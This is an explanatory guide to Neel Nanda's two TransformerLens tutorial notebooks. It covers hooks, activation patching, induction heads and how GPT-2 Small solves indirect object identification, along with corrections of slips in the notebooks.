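# The TransformerLens Main Demo and Exploratory Analysis Demo by Neel Nanda

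## What the two notebooks are and what a reader needs to know first

The TransformerLens Main Demo and the Exploratory Analysis Demo are tutorial notebooks by the researcher Neel Nanda for TransformerLens, a Python library he wrote for looking inside language models. Both open in Colab, Google's service for running Python in a browser, and combine explanation with code and its output. Their field is mechanistic interpretability, the study of a trained model's weights and internal values to work out what algorithm it has learned. Training sets the weights automatically, so nobody wrote the algorithm down. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Nanda compared the work to recovering source code from a compiled program.

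The *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* is a reference arranged by feature. It covers how to load a model, how to store the values the model computes, how to change those values mid-run, and the name and shape of every weight. Its experiments are short and only illustrate the features. It isn't really a beginner's course, and Nanda refers people who want a gentler start to a tutorial by Callum McDougall.

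TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo* instead focuses on how GPT-2 Small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, picks the right name to finish a sentence about two people. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) had already traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's attention heads, sorted them into seven classes and tested the explanation against three quantitative criteria. Nanda sets out to find suggestive evidence for the same mechanism quickly, and says he will "skimp on rigour". He also admits to "cheating somewhat", because he knows the answer while he brainstorms hypotheses. The notebook is therefore good evidence that a few standard tools can quickly point to the right components, but weaker evidence about how they would fare on a behaviour nobody has explained yet.

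### Why Nanda wrote the library

Nanda worked on Anthropic's interpretability team with Chris Olah before leaving to do independent research. In his creator's note for TransformerLens, he describes getting "extremely frustrated" with the open-source software available. He found excellent tools for using or training models, such as HuggingFace and DeepSpeed, but very little for examining how a model works internally. So in 2022 he wrote TransformerLens, which he first called EasyTransformer.

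Nanda based the design of TransformerLens on Garcon, a tool he had used at Anthropic, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues describe in *Garcon* (2021). A researcher starts a server that holds a language model and connects to it from a notebook. The model has named "probe points", where the researcher can attach their own function. When the computation reaches a probe point, the function receives the values there. Any new values it returns replace the old ones for the rest of the run; if it returns nothing, the run continues unchanged. With a few lines of code, the researcher can save an activation (any value the model computes on the way from input to output) or set a neuron to zero and see what stops working. TransformerLens provides the same mechanism, called hooks.

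Garcon also had to support models too large for one graphics processor, or even one computer. When Nanda wrote the Main Demo, TransformerLens could not split a model across several processors, but this mattered little to his intended users. As he says in the creator's note, many open problems need only a small model and a Colab notebook.

Nanda did carry over a concern with waiting time. Elhage and colleagues borrow the phrase "time to first plot" from users of the Julia programming language, and credit Garcon with cutting it drastically, since a server can keep a commonly used model loaded between experiments. Nanda wants the gap between having an idea and seeing the result to be as small as possible, so that research can "feel like play". This is largely why the notebooks use one-line commands and short prompts, and show a heat map after almost every experiment. Working this quickly also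 makes it easy to stop at a suggestive plot without testing it further.

### GPT-2 Small, from tokens to logits

Both notebooks use GPT-2 Small, the smallest of the four GPT-2 models. It predicts the next piece of a text. The easiest way to learn its parts is to follow a prompt through them, such as Nanda's "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to".

**Tokens.** The model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list of 50,257. (The Main Demo's list of sizes misprints this as 50267, but the weight shapes printed further down have the right number.) A token usually includes the space before it, so " Mary" and "Mary" are different tokens, and the correct answer in the notebooks is " Mary", with the space. TransformerLens also puts a special marker at the start of the text. OpenAI did not train GPT-2 with that marker, but Nanda finds that the model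 often behaves more stably with it. The sentence is 15 tokens long, including the marker. Counting from zero, " Mary" is at position 4, the second " John" at position 10 and the final " to" at position 14.

The **embedding** turns each token into a list of 768 numbers, using a table with one row for each token in the vocabulary. A second table gives another 768 numbers for the token's position, and the model sums the two lists element by element. The second table has only 1,024 rows, one per position, so GPT-2 can't take more than 1,024 tokens at once.

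That sum is the starting value of the **residual stream**, a running total that the model keeps at every token position. Each later component reads the total and adds its output to it. The final value at position 14 is exactly the embedding plus everything the layers added there, so Nanda can later measure how much each part contributed.

GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. Before either one reads the stream, a step called LayerNorm standardizes the 768 numbers by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scaling and shift.

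**Attention heads.** Each attention layer has 12 heads that work in parallel, so the model has 144 heads. L9H6 means head 6 in layer 9, with both counted from zero. Heads are the only components that move information between positions. At each position, a head computes three vectors of 64 numbers from the stream: a query, a key and a value. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* describes the query as what a position is looking for, the key as what a position has to offer, and the value as the information it would share. To calculate how much information to move from " Mary" at position 4 to " to" at position 14, the head multiplies the query at position 14 by the key at position 4, number by number, and adds up the products. It does the same for every position up to and including 14, then converts the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The weights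 for all positions together form the head's attention pattern. The head uses position 14's weights to average the value vectors, expands the result from 64 numbers to 768, and adds it to the stream at position 14.

Attention heads can only use information from the current position and earlier ones. When the model processes " Mary" at position 4, it has no access to the second " John" at position 10, which is the first position where it can detect that a name has been repeated.

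An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. It expands the position's 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each, and compresses the result back to 768. Roughly speaking, attention moves information between positions, and MLPs process it within each position.

**Unembedding and logits.** After the last layer and one more LayerNorm, the unembedding matrix turns the stream at each position into 50,257 logits, one for each token that could come next. The model converts these raw scores into probabilities. For the name task, only the logits at the last position matter.

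The size of the model causes some confusion, because the notebooks describe it as having 80M parameters in some places and 85M in another, while Hugging Face's *GPT-2* model card has 124M. The library's own code, reproduced in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/config/HookedTransformerConfig.py* (2026), explains most of the gap. It counts only the weight matrices inside the layers and leaves out embeddings, biases and LayerNorm, on the grounds that research on scaling laws found the count without embeddings more meaningful. Working through the shapes gives:

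| Part | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Attention weights, 12 layers | 28,311,552 |
| MLP weights, 12 layers | 56,623,104 |
| **Library's count ("85M")** | **84,934,656** |
| Token embedding (50,257 × 768) | 38,597,376 |
| Position embedding (1,024 × 768) | 786,432 |
| Biases and LayerNorm | 121,344 |
| **Full count ("124M")** | **124,439,808** |

The "80M" looks like a looser rounding of the same 84.9 million. The token table appears only once because GPT-2 uses the same numbers for embedding and unembedding. But TransformerLens stores them as two separate matrices, so counting the loaded model's weights gives about 163 million.

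### The task and how the notebooks score it

The name-completion task is indirect object identification, or IOI. Each prompt is a sentence that introduces two people, repeats one of their names as the giver of something, and stops just before the recipient. In "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", John is the subject and Mary is the indirect object, so the right continuation is " Mary". You can solve the task with a simple rule, which is to choose the name that has not been repeated. Wang and colleagues liked the task because it uses real English and has an algorithm a person can write down.

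GPT-2 Small does this task well. Across 100,000 sentences that Wang and colleagues generated from 15 templates, the model gave the indirect object a higher probability than the subject 99.3% of the time. The average probability of the right name was only 49%. Much of the remaining probability goes to other reasonable continuations, such as " the" or " them".

This is why the IOI experiments in both notebooks don't use the probability of " Mary" as their score. They use the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Write $z_t$ for the logit of token $t$. The model turns logits into probabilities by

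$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \log p_t = z_t - \log\sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

The last term is the same for every token. Subtract one name from the other and it cancels:

$$\log p_{\text{Mary}} - \log p_{\text{John}} = z_{\text{Mary}} - z_{\text{John}}.$$

The logit difference is therefore the difference in log probabilities, and raising $e$ to that power gives the odds of the correct name against the wrong one. A difference of 0 means the model gives both names the same probability, and a negative difference means it gives the wrong name a higher probability. A difference of 3.5 means odds of $e^{3.5} \approx 33$ to 1.

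In one prompt from the Exploratory Analysis Demo, John and Mary go to a store, and the text breaks off at "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model gives " Mary" a logit of 18.09 and a probability of 70.07%, and " John" a logit of 15.35 and a probability of 4.54%. The logit difference is 2.74, and $e^{2.74}$ is about 15.5, which matches the probability ratio of 15.4 up to rounding. The token " the" is slightly more probable than " John" here, but Nanda deliberately leaves it out of the logit difference to isolate how the model chooses between the names from whether it says a name at all.

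For the main analysis, Nanda uses eight prompts, made from four sentence templates that are each run twice with the two names swapping roles. GPT-2 favours " John" over " Mary" regardless of context, and including both versions cancels that bias out of the average. The average logit difference is 3.552, very close to the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured on their 100,000 sentences. I would not read too much into the match, since the individual prompts range from 1.72 to 5.767, or from odds of under 6 to 1 up to roughly 320 to 1. Nanda's "33 times" is a typical figure for a quite uneven set.

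### What the code assumes

Nanda expects readers to be comfortable with ordinary Python, including passing one function to another as an argument. Every hook is a function passed this way. Several hooks also use `functools.partial`, a standard Python tool that fixes some of a function's arguments in advance.

PyTorch is the standard library for neural networks, and a reader mainly needs to know about its tensors, which are arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions. Most of the difficulty in following the code is knowing what each dimension stands for. For example, the logits for Nanda's eight prompts have shape 8 × 15 × 50,257 (prompt, position, token), and `logits[:, -1, :]` selects the logits at the last position of every prompt. The notebooks also import einops and fancy_einsum, two small packages for rearranging and multiplying tensors using named dimensions. Nearly all the mathematics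 is matrix multiplication and dot products.

Readers don't need to know how to train a model. Both notebooks only run trained models, so they turn off PyTorch's gradient calculations in their opening cells. Nanda recommends choosing a GPU in Colab's settings, but the Main Demo's saved output shows that the published version ran on a CPU.

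## Main Demo: reading, changing and patching activations

### Caching

The first tool in the Main Demo, `model.run_with_cache(tokens)`, runs the model once and returns the logits along with a cache of its activations, which the user can look up by name. Nanda tries it on a 33-token sentence from the abstract of the GPT-2 paper and looks up the attention patterns of layer 0. They have shape 12 × 33 × 33, one grid per head. In each grid, the rows are the positions that attend (destinations) and the columns are the positions they attend to (sources). Positions can't attend to later ones, so every entry above the diagonal is zero.

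Caching every activation takes little memory for a short sentence. Based on the activation shapes that TransformerLens prints for one layer, these 33 tokens need about 24 MB across all 12 layers. A full-length prompt of 1,024 tokens would need about 1.9 GB, mostly because the attention grids grow with the square of the length. Two arguments reduce memory use. `names_filter` limits the cache to selected activations, and `stop_at_layer=1` ends the run before layer 1, which also avoids computing the other 11 layers. Nanda uses both to fetch the layer 0 patterns again and checks that they match the first set exactly. A run that stops early never reaches the unembedding, so it produces no logits.

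### Hooks

Each hook is a function that takes the activation's current value and the hook point (the object that marks the place in the model). Like a function at one of Garcon's probe points, it can return a tensor to replace the activation, or return nothing to leave it unchanged. However, editing the tensor in place changes the run whether or not the hook returns anything.

The clearest illustration is a toy network near the end of the notebook. It squares its input and adds 3, then squares the result and subtracts 4. An input of 5 goes to 25, 28, 784 and finally 780. Nanda attaches a hook to the second square that returns 0 in place of 784, and the output becomes 0 − 4 = −4. (His text gives −5, which is a slip.)

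PyTorch's built-in hooks act on whole layers, so they give access only to a layer's inputs and outputs. The attention pattern is computed partway through an attention layer, so Nanda puts a hook point around each activation to make it accessible. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* describes a hook point as a module that returns its input unchanged and uses an ordinary PyTorch hook underneath. The page also lists different hook names for the model class introduced in version 3, which apply unless the user turns on a compatibility mode.

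Hooks stay attached to the model until something removes them. `run_with_hooks` attaches hooks for one run and then removes them, but Nanda warns that an error inside a hook can stop the function before it removes them. Later runs then give wrong numbers without any error message. Calling `model.reset_hooks()` removes the leftover hooks and is the first thing to try when results stop making sense.

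### Removing a head

Nanda's first experiment with hooks is an ablation, which removes a component's contribution to see what changes. The hook receives the value vectors of layer 0, with shape 1 × 33 × 12 × 64 (prompt, position, head, vector), and sets one head's share to zero:

```python
def remove_head(value, hook):
    value[:, :, 8, :] = 0
    return value
```

Removing the head raises the loss from 3.999 to 5.453. The loss is the average of −log *p* over the text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Since $e^{5.453-3.999} \approx 4.3$, the typical probability of the right token falls to less than a quarter of what it was. Nanda writes that he is removing head 7, but his code removes head 8, so the result is for L0H8.

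Even then, the number is unreliable. An early copy of the notebook in the TransformerLens documentation has the same code and the same starting loss, but its loss after ablation is only 4.117. Neither version explains the difference. Something in the library or its setup presumably changed between the two runs, so a reader who cares about L0H8 should rerun the cell.

Zero is also an arbitrary replacement value. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that an activation of zero has no special meaning to the model. Setting a head's output to zero may give the rest of the network inputs unlike those it received in training, and some of the damage comes from that. One alternative is mean ablation, which replaces the head's output with its average over many prompts. In the LessWrong post *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives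 this 1*, zeroing a head in the model Gemma-2-2B cut the activity of one learned feature by 57%, while mean ablation of the same head raised it by 7%. This example covers only one feature in one layer, but it shows that a zero-ablation result can depend heavily on the choice of zero as the replacement value.

### Activation patching

Activation patching avoids the zero by putting in a value from another run of the same model. Nanda applies it to the name-completion task with two prompts that differ in one word. Both begin "After John and Mary went to the store", and they continue:

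- **Clean:** "Mary gave a bottle of milk to" (the answer is " John")
- **Corrupted:** "John gave a bottle of milk to" (the answer is " Mary")

Nanda takes the logit difference as " John" minus " Mary" for both prompts. It is 4.276 on the clean prompt and −2.738 on the corrupted one, so the model gets both right. Nanda caches the clean run. He then runs the corrupted prompt again with a single activation overwritten by its clean value, and measures how far the answer moves back towards " John":

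$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

The denominator is 4.276 + 2.738 = 7.014. Some values:

| Patched logit difference | Score |
|---|---|
| −2.738 (the patch changed nothing) | 0 |
| 0 (the names are equally likely) | 2.738 / 7.014 ≈ 0.39 |
| 0.769 (halfway between the two runs) | 0.5 |
| 4.276 (the clean answer is fully back) | 1 |

A patch can score below 0 if it pushes the answer further towards " Mary", or above 1 if it pushes the answer past the clean result. The two names are equally likely at a score of 0.39 instead of 0.5 because the model favors " John" by an average of 0.769 on this pair of prompts.

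Nanda patches the residual stream at the start of each layer, one position at a time. The prompt has 17 tokens, counting the marker at the start, and the model has 12 layers, so this takes 204 runs. He plots the scores as a heat map with a row for each layer and a column for each position.

Parts of the heat map follow from the setup alone. The prompts are identical before position 10, where the clean prompt has its second " Mary", and attention at each position uses only that position and earlier ones. Patching a position before 10 therefore replaces a value with the same value, so the score is 0 in every row. In the top row, patching position 10 swaps in the clean word before any layer has run. This turns the corrupted prompt into the clean one, so the score must be 1.

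The experiment shows that the information stays at position 10 through the early and middle layers, and then the high scores move to the final " to" at position 16. Nanda puts the move in layers 7 and 8. He patched at the start of each layer, so a change between the rows for layers 7 and 8 happened inside layer 7. Only attention heads can move information between positions, so heads in those layers must be moving it, but the plot doesn't show which ones. The Exploratory Analysis Demo patches heads individually to identify them.

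Nanda describes the computation as "extremely localised". The plot supports that for only one piece of information, who did the giving. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching only picks up what differs between the two prompts. Any part of the model that predicts that a name should come next behaves the same on both, so it doesn't appear in the plot.

The direction of the patch also matters. Copying clean values into a corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising, tests whether an activation is enough to restore the answer, not whether the model needs it. If a result depends on two components, A and B, both working, restoring A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted, so A looks irrelevant. Copying a corrupted value of A into a clean run, which is called noising, would break the result and show that the model needs A. The Main Demo doesn't include noising.

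They also warn that a patch can produce a false positive by damaging the model, which can pull the two names' logits together without restoring any information about the right answer. In Nanda's setup, a logit difference of 0 already scores 0.39, so a middling score alone is weak evidence. Damage that only evens out the two logits can't raise the score much above 0.39, though. It is worth looking at each logit separately before trusting a score around 0.4.

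Nanda credits activation patching to the ROME paper by Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues, which corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the embeddings of key words. The Main Demo swaps a name instead. Zhang and Nanda (2023) later compared the two methods in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* and found that they identify different components. On the name task, noise made head L0H10 appear to hurt performance, although earlier evidence indicated that it helps detect the repeated name. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms, and they recommend swapping words and measuring the effect with the logit difference.

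### Finding induction heads

Hooks can also read activations without changing them. Nanda demonstrates this by searching for induction heads, which find an earlier copy of the current token and attend to the token after it. If an article has already mentioned Michael Jordan, an induction head at the next " Michael" attends to the earlier " Jordan" and makes the model more likely to predict " Jordan" next.

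An induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues explain in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that the earlier head copies information about each token into the position after it. The position holding " Jordan" then carries a record that " Michael" came before, and the induction head can search for that record. This is why they found induction heads in two-layer attention-only models but not in one-layer ones.

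Nanda's test uses ten sequences of 50 random tokens, each sequence repeated once. Because the tokens are random, the model can predict the second half well only by copying the first. Its loss is very high for the first 50 tokens and drops sharply once the repeat begins.

To find the heads responsible, take a token at position 60. Its first copy is at position 10 and the token after that copy is at 11, which is 49 places back. The induction score of a head is its average attention to the position exactly 49 places back. A single hook, attached to every activation whose name ends in "pattern", computes this for all 144 heads in one run, and L5H5 scores extremely highly. (A comment in the code says the average covers only the second half. It actually starts one position early, at a token with nothing to copy, which lowers a perfect head's score by about 2%.)

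This measures only half of what an induction head does. By Olsson and colleagues' definition, the head must attend to the right token and also raise that token's logit. A head could attend perfectly without raising the logit. L5H5 is a very strong candidate on this evidence, but whether it copies the token needs a separate check.

Nanda then repeats the search on DistilGPT-2, which has half as many layers, by copying the code and changing the model's name. For readers who don't want to write their own hooks, TransformerLens' *Tutorials* page lists a Head Detector notebook that finds several common types of head automatically.

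In the last example of the Main Demo, Nanda tests when induction appears during training. He had trained a family of small models and saved copies, or checkpoints, along the way. He loads five checkpoints of the two-layer model `solu-2l`, from about 22 million, 200 million, 500 million, 1.6 billion and 21.8 billion tokens into training, and measures the loss on the second half of repeated random sequences. The tokens come from a list of 20,000, so guessing at random from the list would give a loss of ln 20,000 ≈ 9.9, while guessing at random among the 384 tokens of the first half would give ln 384 ≈ 5.95. The loss falls sharply between 200 and 500 million tokens, but the experiment has no checkpoint in between to show how sudden the change was.

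Olsson and colleagues found such a shift in every multi-layer language model they studied, along with a jump in the model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. Nanda notes that his model shifts notably earlier than theirs and says he doesn't know why. Context length may be a factor. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length, though they used a minimal task and a modified architecture.

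### Folding LayerNorm

When TransformerLens loads GPT-2 as a `HookedTransformer`, it rewrites some of the weights by default. The aim is to get as much of LayerNorm out of the way as possible. The library's *further comments* on the method take LayerNorm's operations one at a time. Only the division by the standard deviation is non-linear: doubling the vector leaves its result unchanged, which no matrix can reproduce. Subtracting the mean, multiplying by the learned weights $w$ and adding the learned bias $b$ can all merge into neighbouring weights. Write $\hat{x}$ for the vector after the division, and suppose the next layer multiplies by a matrix $W$ and adds a bias $B$. Then

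$$(\hat{x}\,\mathrm{diag}(w) + b)\,W + B = \hat{x}\,\underbrace{\mathrm{diag}(w)\,W}_{W_{\text{eff}}} + \underbrace{(bW + B)}_{B_{\text{eff}}}$$

For single numbers, multiplying by 2 and adding 1, then multiplying by 3 and adding 4, is the same as multiplying by 6 and adding 7, so the library stores the 6 and the 7. It eliminates the mean subtraction differently. Every layer subtracts the mean before it reads from the stream, so the mean never affects anything, and the library can adjust the weights that write to the stream so that they always write vectors with mean zero. Folding changes the weights but not the model's predictions, although Nanda writes that it simplifies the model "without changing the weights".

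OpenAI trained GPT-2 without a bias on its output logits, but the final LayerNorm has a bias, and folding it through the unembedding matrix produces one number for every token. The model adds these numbers to the logits whatever the prompt. They are generally higher for more common tokens. The comma gets 7.03 and " the" gets 6.98, while " RandomRedditor" gets −3.83.

The bias is 2.8995 for " John" and 1.6034 for " Mary". The gap of 1.296, which Nanda's text rounds to "about 1.2", makes " John" $e^{1.296} \approx 3.66$ times more likely, all else equal. The gap is over a third of the average logit difference of 3.552 in the Exploratory Analysis Demo, where Nanda cancels it by also running each sentence with the names swapped. The patching score doesn't need this step because the same bias is in the clean, corrupted and patched runs and cancels in both subtractions.

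### Mistakes with tokens

Several of the mistakes Nanda warns about come from tokenization. By default, TransformerLens adds a beginning-of-sequence marker, which shifts every token's position by one. In "The cat sat on the mat", " cat" is at position 2 with the marker and position 1 without it. Nanda advises checking the `prepend_bos` setting first when an off-by-one error is unexplained. Someone who tokenizes a question and an answer separately and then joins them should turn the setting off for the answer, or the marker will end up in the middle of the text.

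The marker affects results as well as positions. On a prompt that begins "Claire and Mary went to the shops" and continues with Mary giving away some milk, the logit difference in favour of " Claire" is 6.754 with the marker (odds of about 860 to 1) and 2.782 without it (about 16 to 1). According to Nanda, this happens because a head's attention weights must sum to 1 even when it has nothing useful to read, so heads tend to attend to the first token. If that token is the marker, they can do this without disturbing the first real word.

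Nanda points out that " Claire" with a leading space is one token, but at the start of the text, where there is no space, the name splits into "Cl" and "aire". This split occurs in both runs, so it can't explain the gap on its own. But without the marker, the heads rest on "Cl", which is part of the correct answer, and this may make the gap larger than it would be for a prompt that begins with an ordinary word.

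Names that split into several tokens cause more trouble in patching. If the name is one token in one prompt and two in the other, every later position is misaligned, and the hook copies activations from the wrong words. Nanda recommends using prompts with the same number of tokens and choosing common names such as Tim over names such as Neel, which splits into "Ne" and "el". `model.to_single_token` helps catch split names because it raises an error if its input is more than one token.

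### Factored matrices and the copying score

The remaining tool, the `FactoredMatrix` class, works on weights and needs no prompt. A head turns the stream into a value vector with a 768 × 64 matrix $W_V$, and turns the result back into 768 numbers with a 64 × 768 matrix $W_O$. Their product, $W_{OV} = W_V W_O$, determines what the head writes when it attends to a given position. It is a 768 × 768 matrix, but all the information it carries passes through only 64 numbers. `FactoredMatrix` keeps the two thin matrices separate and works out properties of the product without multiplying them together.

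Nanda uses it to ask whether a head copies what it reads. This depends on the eigenvalues of $W_{OV}$. An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix only stretches or flips, and its eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the amount. A positive eigenvalue means the head writes the same direction it read, which is copying. A negative one means it writes the opposite, and complex eigenvalues go with rotation. The copying score is

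$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}$$

which is 1 when every eigenvalue is positive and −1 when every one is negative. The notebook has a small random example that is easy to check by hand, a 5 × 2 matrix times a 2 × 5 matrix. The product is 5 × 5, but only two of its eigenvalues are non-zero, −6.29 and 2.31. The score would be (−6.29 + 2.31) / (6.29 + 2.31) ≈ −0.46, so this matrix reverses more than it copies.

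The factored form saves memory and compute when Nanda follows a head from input tokens to output logits, using the product $W_E W_V W_O W_U$, where $W_E$ is the token embedding and $W_U$ the unembedding. This matrix has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, so it has 50,257² ≈ 2.5 billion entries and would take about 10 GB for one head at four bytes per entry. The two thin factors take about 26 MB. A product $AB$ has the same non-zero eigenvalues as $BA$, because if $ABv = \lambda v$, then $BA(Bv) = \lambda(Bv)$. Here $BA$ is only 64 × 64, so its eigenvalues are quick to compute, and Nanda gets the scores for all 144 heads in a few seconds.

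L11H11 has a high copying score. Nanda calls the formula "a bit of a hack" that works well in practice, and his evidence for the link between positive eigenvalues and copying is mainly experience. The scores from $W_{OV}$ alone and from the full token-to-token matrix agree closely across the heads, with some outliers that he can't explain. He doesn't return to L5H5, although its copying score would be a quick first check on whether it copies the tokens it attends to.

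## Exploratory Analysis Demo: tracing one behaviour through GPT-2 Small

The Main Demo shows each tool on a separate small example. The Exploratory Analysis Demo uses several of them in sequence to work out how GPT-2 Small completes "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to" with " Mary". Nanda starts at the output, finds the attention heads that write the answer, and then looks for the earlier heads that determine which name they write.

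### Checking the behaviour and writing down guesses

Nanda first checks that there is a behaviour to explain. On the prompt about the bottle of milk, GPT-2 Small gives " Mary" a probability of 70% and " John" 5%. One prompt could be a fluke, so he builds the eight prompts described earlier. All eight have 15 tokens, with names at positions 2, 4 and 10, so he can average results at each position.

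The model's measured accuracy depends on the scoring. Wang and colleagues report 99.3%, counting a prompt as correct if the model scores the correct name above the wrong one. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports only 79.7%, probably because the correct name also had to beat words such as " the".

Before experimenting, Nanda writes down how a transformer might do this. Counting names from the final " to" looks hard, because a head that puts 0.3 of its attention on each of two " John" tokens collects the same information as one that puts 0.6 on a single " John". The second " John" is an easier place to notice the repeat, since a head there only needs to look for an earlier copy of the current token. He therefore expects one head to detect the repeat at position 10 and another to carry that fact to position 14. After that he sees two options:

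- The model collects both names at position 14, and an MLP layer erases the repeated one.
- A head at position 14 avoids " John" because of the information about the repeat, attends to " Mary", and copies it.

If the first is right, MLP layers should contribute a lot directly to the logit difference. If the second is right, the contributions should come from heads that attend to " Mary". Predictions like these make the later plots easier to read, though Nanda also warns against clinging to a guess that the data contradict.

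### Working backwards from the logits

Direct logit attribution separates the two options. The final residual stream at position 14 is a sum of vectors $c_i$, one from each component. With LayerNorm folded into the weights, the model only has to divide this sum by a scale $s$, multiply by the unembedding matrix and add a bias. Let $u$ be the unembedding vector for " Mary" minus the one for " John". Then

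$$z_{\text{Mary}} - z_{\text{John}} = \sum_i \frac{c_i \cdot u}{s} + (b_{\text{Mary}} - b_{\text{John}})$$

The bias term cancels when Nanda averages over each pair of prompts. His sum comes to 3.552, which matches the model's own output. The split is exact for the run that produced it, but it doesn't predict the effect of removing a component, because $s$ and the later components can change in response.

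The logit lens adds these contributions up in order. After each attention or MLP layer, Nanda treats the current residual stream as if it were the final one and computes its logit difference. The model can't do the task at all until layer 7. Nearly all of the improvement comes from attention layer 9, and the logit difference then shrinks in layers 10 and 11.

Splitting the total by layer shows that the direct contributions come from attention, which favours the second option. The MLPs are still relevant, though. Wang and colleagues found that the model still did well when they removed any single MLP after the first, but failed when they removed all of them.

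Only a few of the 144 heads contribute much. L9H6 and L9H9 push strongly towards the right name, with L9H9 adding 2.99, while L10H7 and L11H10 push towards the wrong one. Nanda says L10H7 makes the wrong name seven times more likely, a contribution of about −1.9 ($\ln 7 \approx 1.9$). Heads of both kinds attend from " to" to " Mary", so they read the same name but write it with opposite signs.

### Patching the earlier heads

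Direct logit attribution misses any head that affects the answer only through other heads. For example, a head that detects the repeat at position 10 writes nothing at position 14. Nanda finds such heads with activation patching, which copies activations from a clean run into a corrupted one.

His corrupted prompts are the same eight with the members of each pair exchanged, so their average logit difference is exactly the reverse, −3.55. A patched difference of 0 therefore scores 0.5, compared with 0.39 in the Main Demo. (The notebook says that clean and corrupted prompts differ in the name of the indirect object. The word that changes is the second mention of the subject.)

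Patching the residual stream takes 180 runs and again shows the information moving from position 10 to position 14 around layers 7 and 8. Patching whole layers also shows that early attention layers matter at position 10 and later ones at position 14. Layers 7 and 8 matter a lot here even though they contribute little directly to the logits, so they must be passing information to later layers. MLPs have little effect, except for the one in layer 0. Nanda suspects that this MLP acts as an extension of the embedding in GPT-2 Small, which would make it matter wherever the input token differs.

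He then patches each head's output, and after that its value vectors and its attention pattern separately. The pattern determines where a head reads from, and the values determine what it picks up there. The ten most important heads fall into three groups:

| Group | Heads | Attention in the first prompt | Patch that matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | L3H0 | second " John" to first " John" | pattern |
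| Early | L5H5, L6H9 | second " John" to the token after the first | pattern |
| Middle | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | " to" to second " John" | values |
| Late | L9H9, L10H7, L11H10 | " to" to " Mary" | pattern |

This suggests a three-step algorithm. The early heads detect that " John" has appeared before, the middle heads move that information to the last position, and the late heads use it to attend to " Mary" instead of " John".

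The split between values and patterns is less independent evidence than it looks, because the clean and corrupted prompts are identical before position 10. Value vectors from those positions are therefore identical too, and patching them changes nothing. A head that reads a name in the first clause can respond only to the pattern patch. So the split shows whether a head reads from before position 10 or from the part of the sentence that changed.

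### Comparing the result with the full circuit

Wang and colleagues call L3H0 a duplicate token head, the four middle heads S-inhibition heads (S for subject), L9H6 and L9H9 name movers, and L10H7 and L11H10 negative name movers. L5H5 and L6H9 are induction heads. The first appears as L5H0 in the notebook's text, but the code plots heads 65 and 81, which are L5H5 and L6H9 (5 × 12 + 5 and 6 × 12 + 9).

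Nanda confirms this with repeated random tokens, much as in the Main Demo. (His explanation calls the activation `hook_attn`, but the working code uses `hook_pattern`.) He is surprised to find induction heads here, since the task doesn't depend on which word followed the first " John". He guesses that the model reused heads it already had.

Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the induction and duplicate token heads with outputs from sentences where the repeated name first appeared in a different place. This did at least 88% as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing the name but keeping its position did less than 8% as much. The early heads therefore mostly pass on the position of the first copy, and the name movers avoid that position.

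The quick method finds 11 of the circuit's 26 heads, counting L9H6, including all four S-inhibition heads. It misses all the previous token heads and backup name movers. Previous token heads act just after the first mention of the subject, at a position where the clean and corrupted prompts are identical, so this patching experiment can't detect their effect there. Backup name movers do little until the main name movers are disabled.

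Wang and colleagues gave the number of heads as 28 in their abstract for the 2023 ICLR conference and revised it to 26 in the current version of the paper. According to the notebook, they added L9H0 and removed L11H3, but that swap leaves the total unchanged, so they must have made other revisions. The classes described in the current text contain 23 heads, and the minor heads shown in brackets in the diagram presumably make up the rest.

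Researchers now use this list as a reference for checking other methods. *CircuitKIT* (2026) calls IOI the most-replicated task in circuit discovery and compares the output of six automated methods with the known heads. The list is incomplete, though. The circuit alone achieves 87% of the full model's logit difference, but Wang and colleagues also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. The worst set produced a mismatch of 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

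### Why removing L9H9 barely matters

The notebook ends by ablating L9H9, which contributes 2.99 of the 3.55. Setting the head's output to zero at the last position would leave about 0.57 if the rest of the model didn't change, but the code prints 2.92. (The notebook's text gives 2.99, which is the head's contribution.) Other parts of the model have compensated for 2.35 of the missing 2.99, or 79%.

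Nanda first considers the final LayerNorm. Removing L9H9 makes the residual stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything else counts for more. On average the scale changes by a factor of 1.042. But 0.57 × 1.042 is 0.59, so this explains only about 0.02 of the gap. Most of the rest comes from two heads:

| Change | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| Predicted after removing L9H9 | 0.57 |
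| After the change of scale (+0.02) | 0.59 |
| L10H7 pushes less towards the wrong name (about +1) | 1.6 |
| L10H10 pushes more towards the right name (about +0.8) | 2.4 |
| Other changes (about +0.5) | 2.92 |

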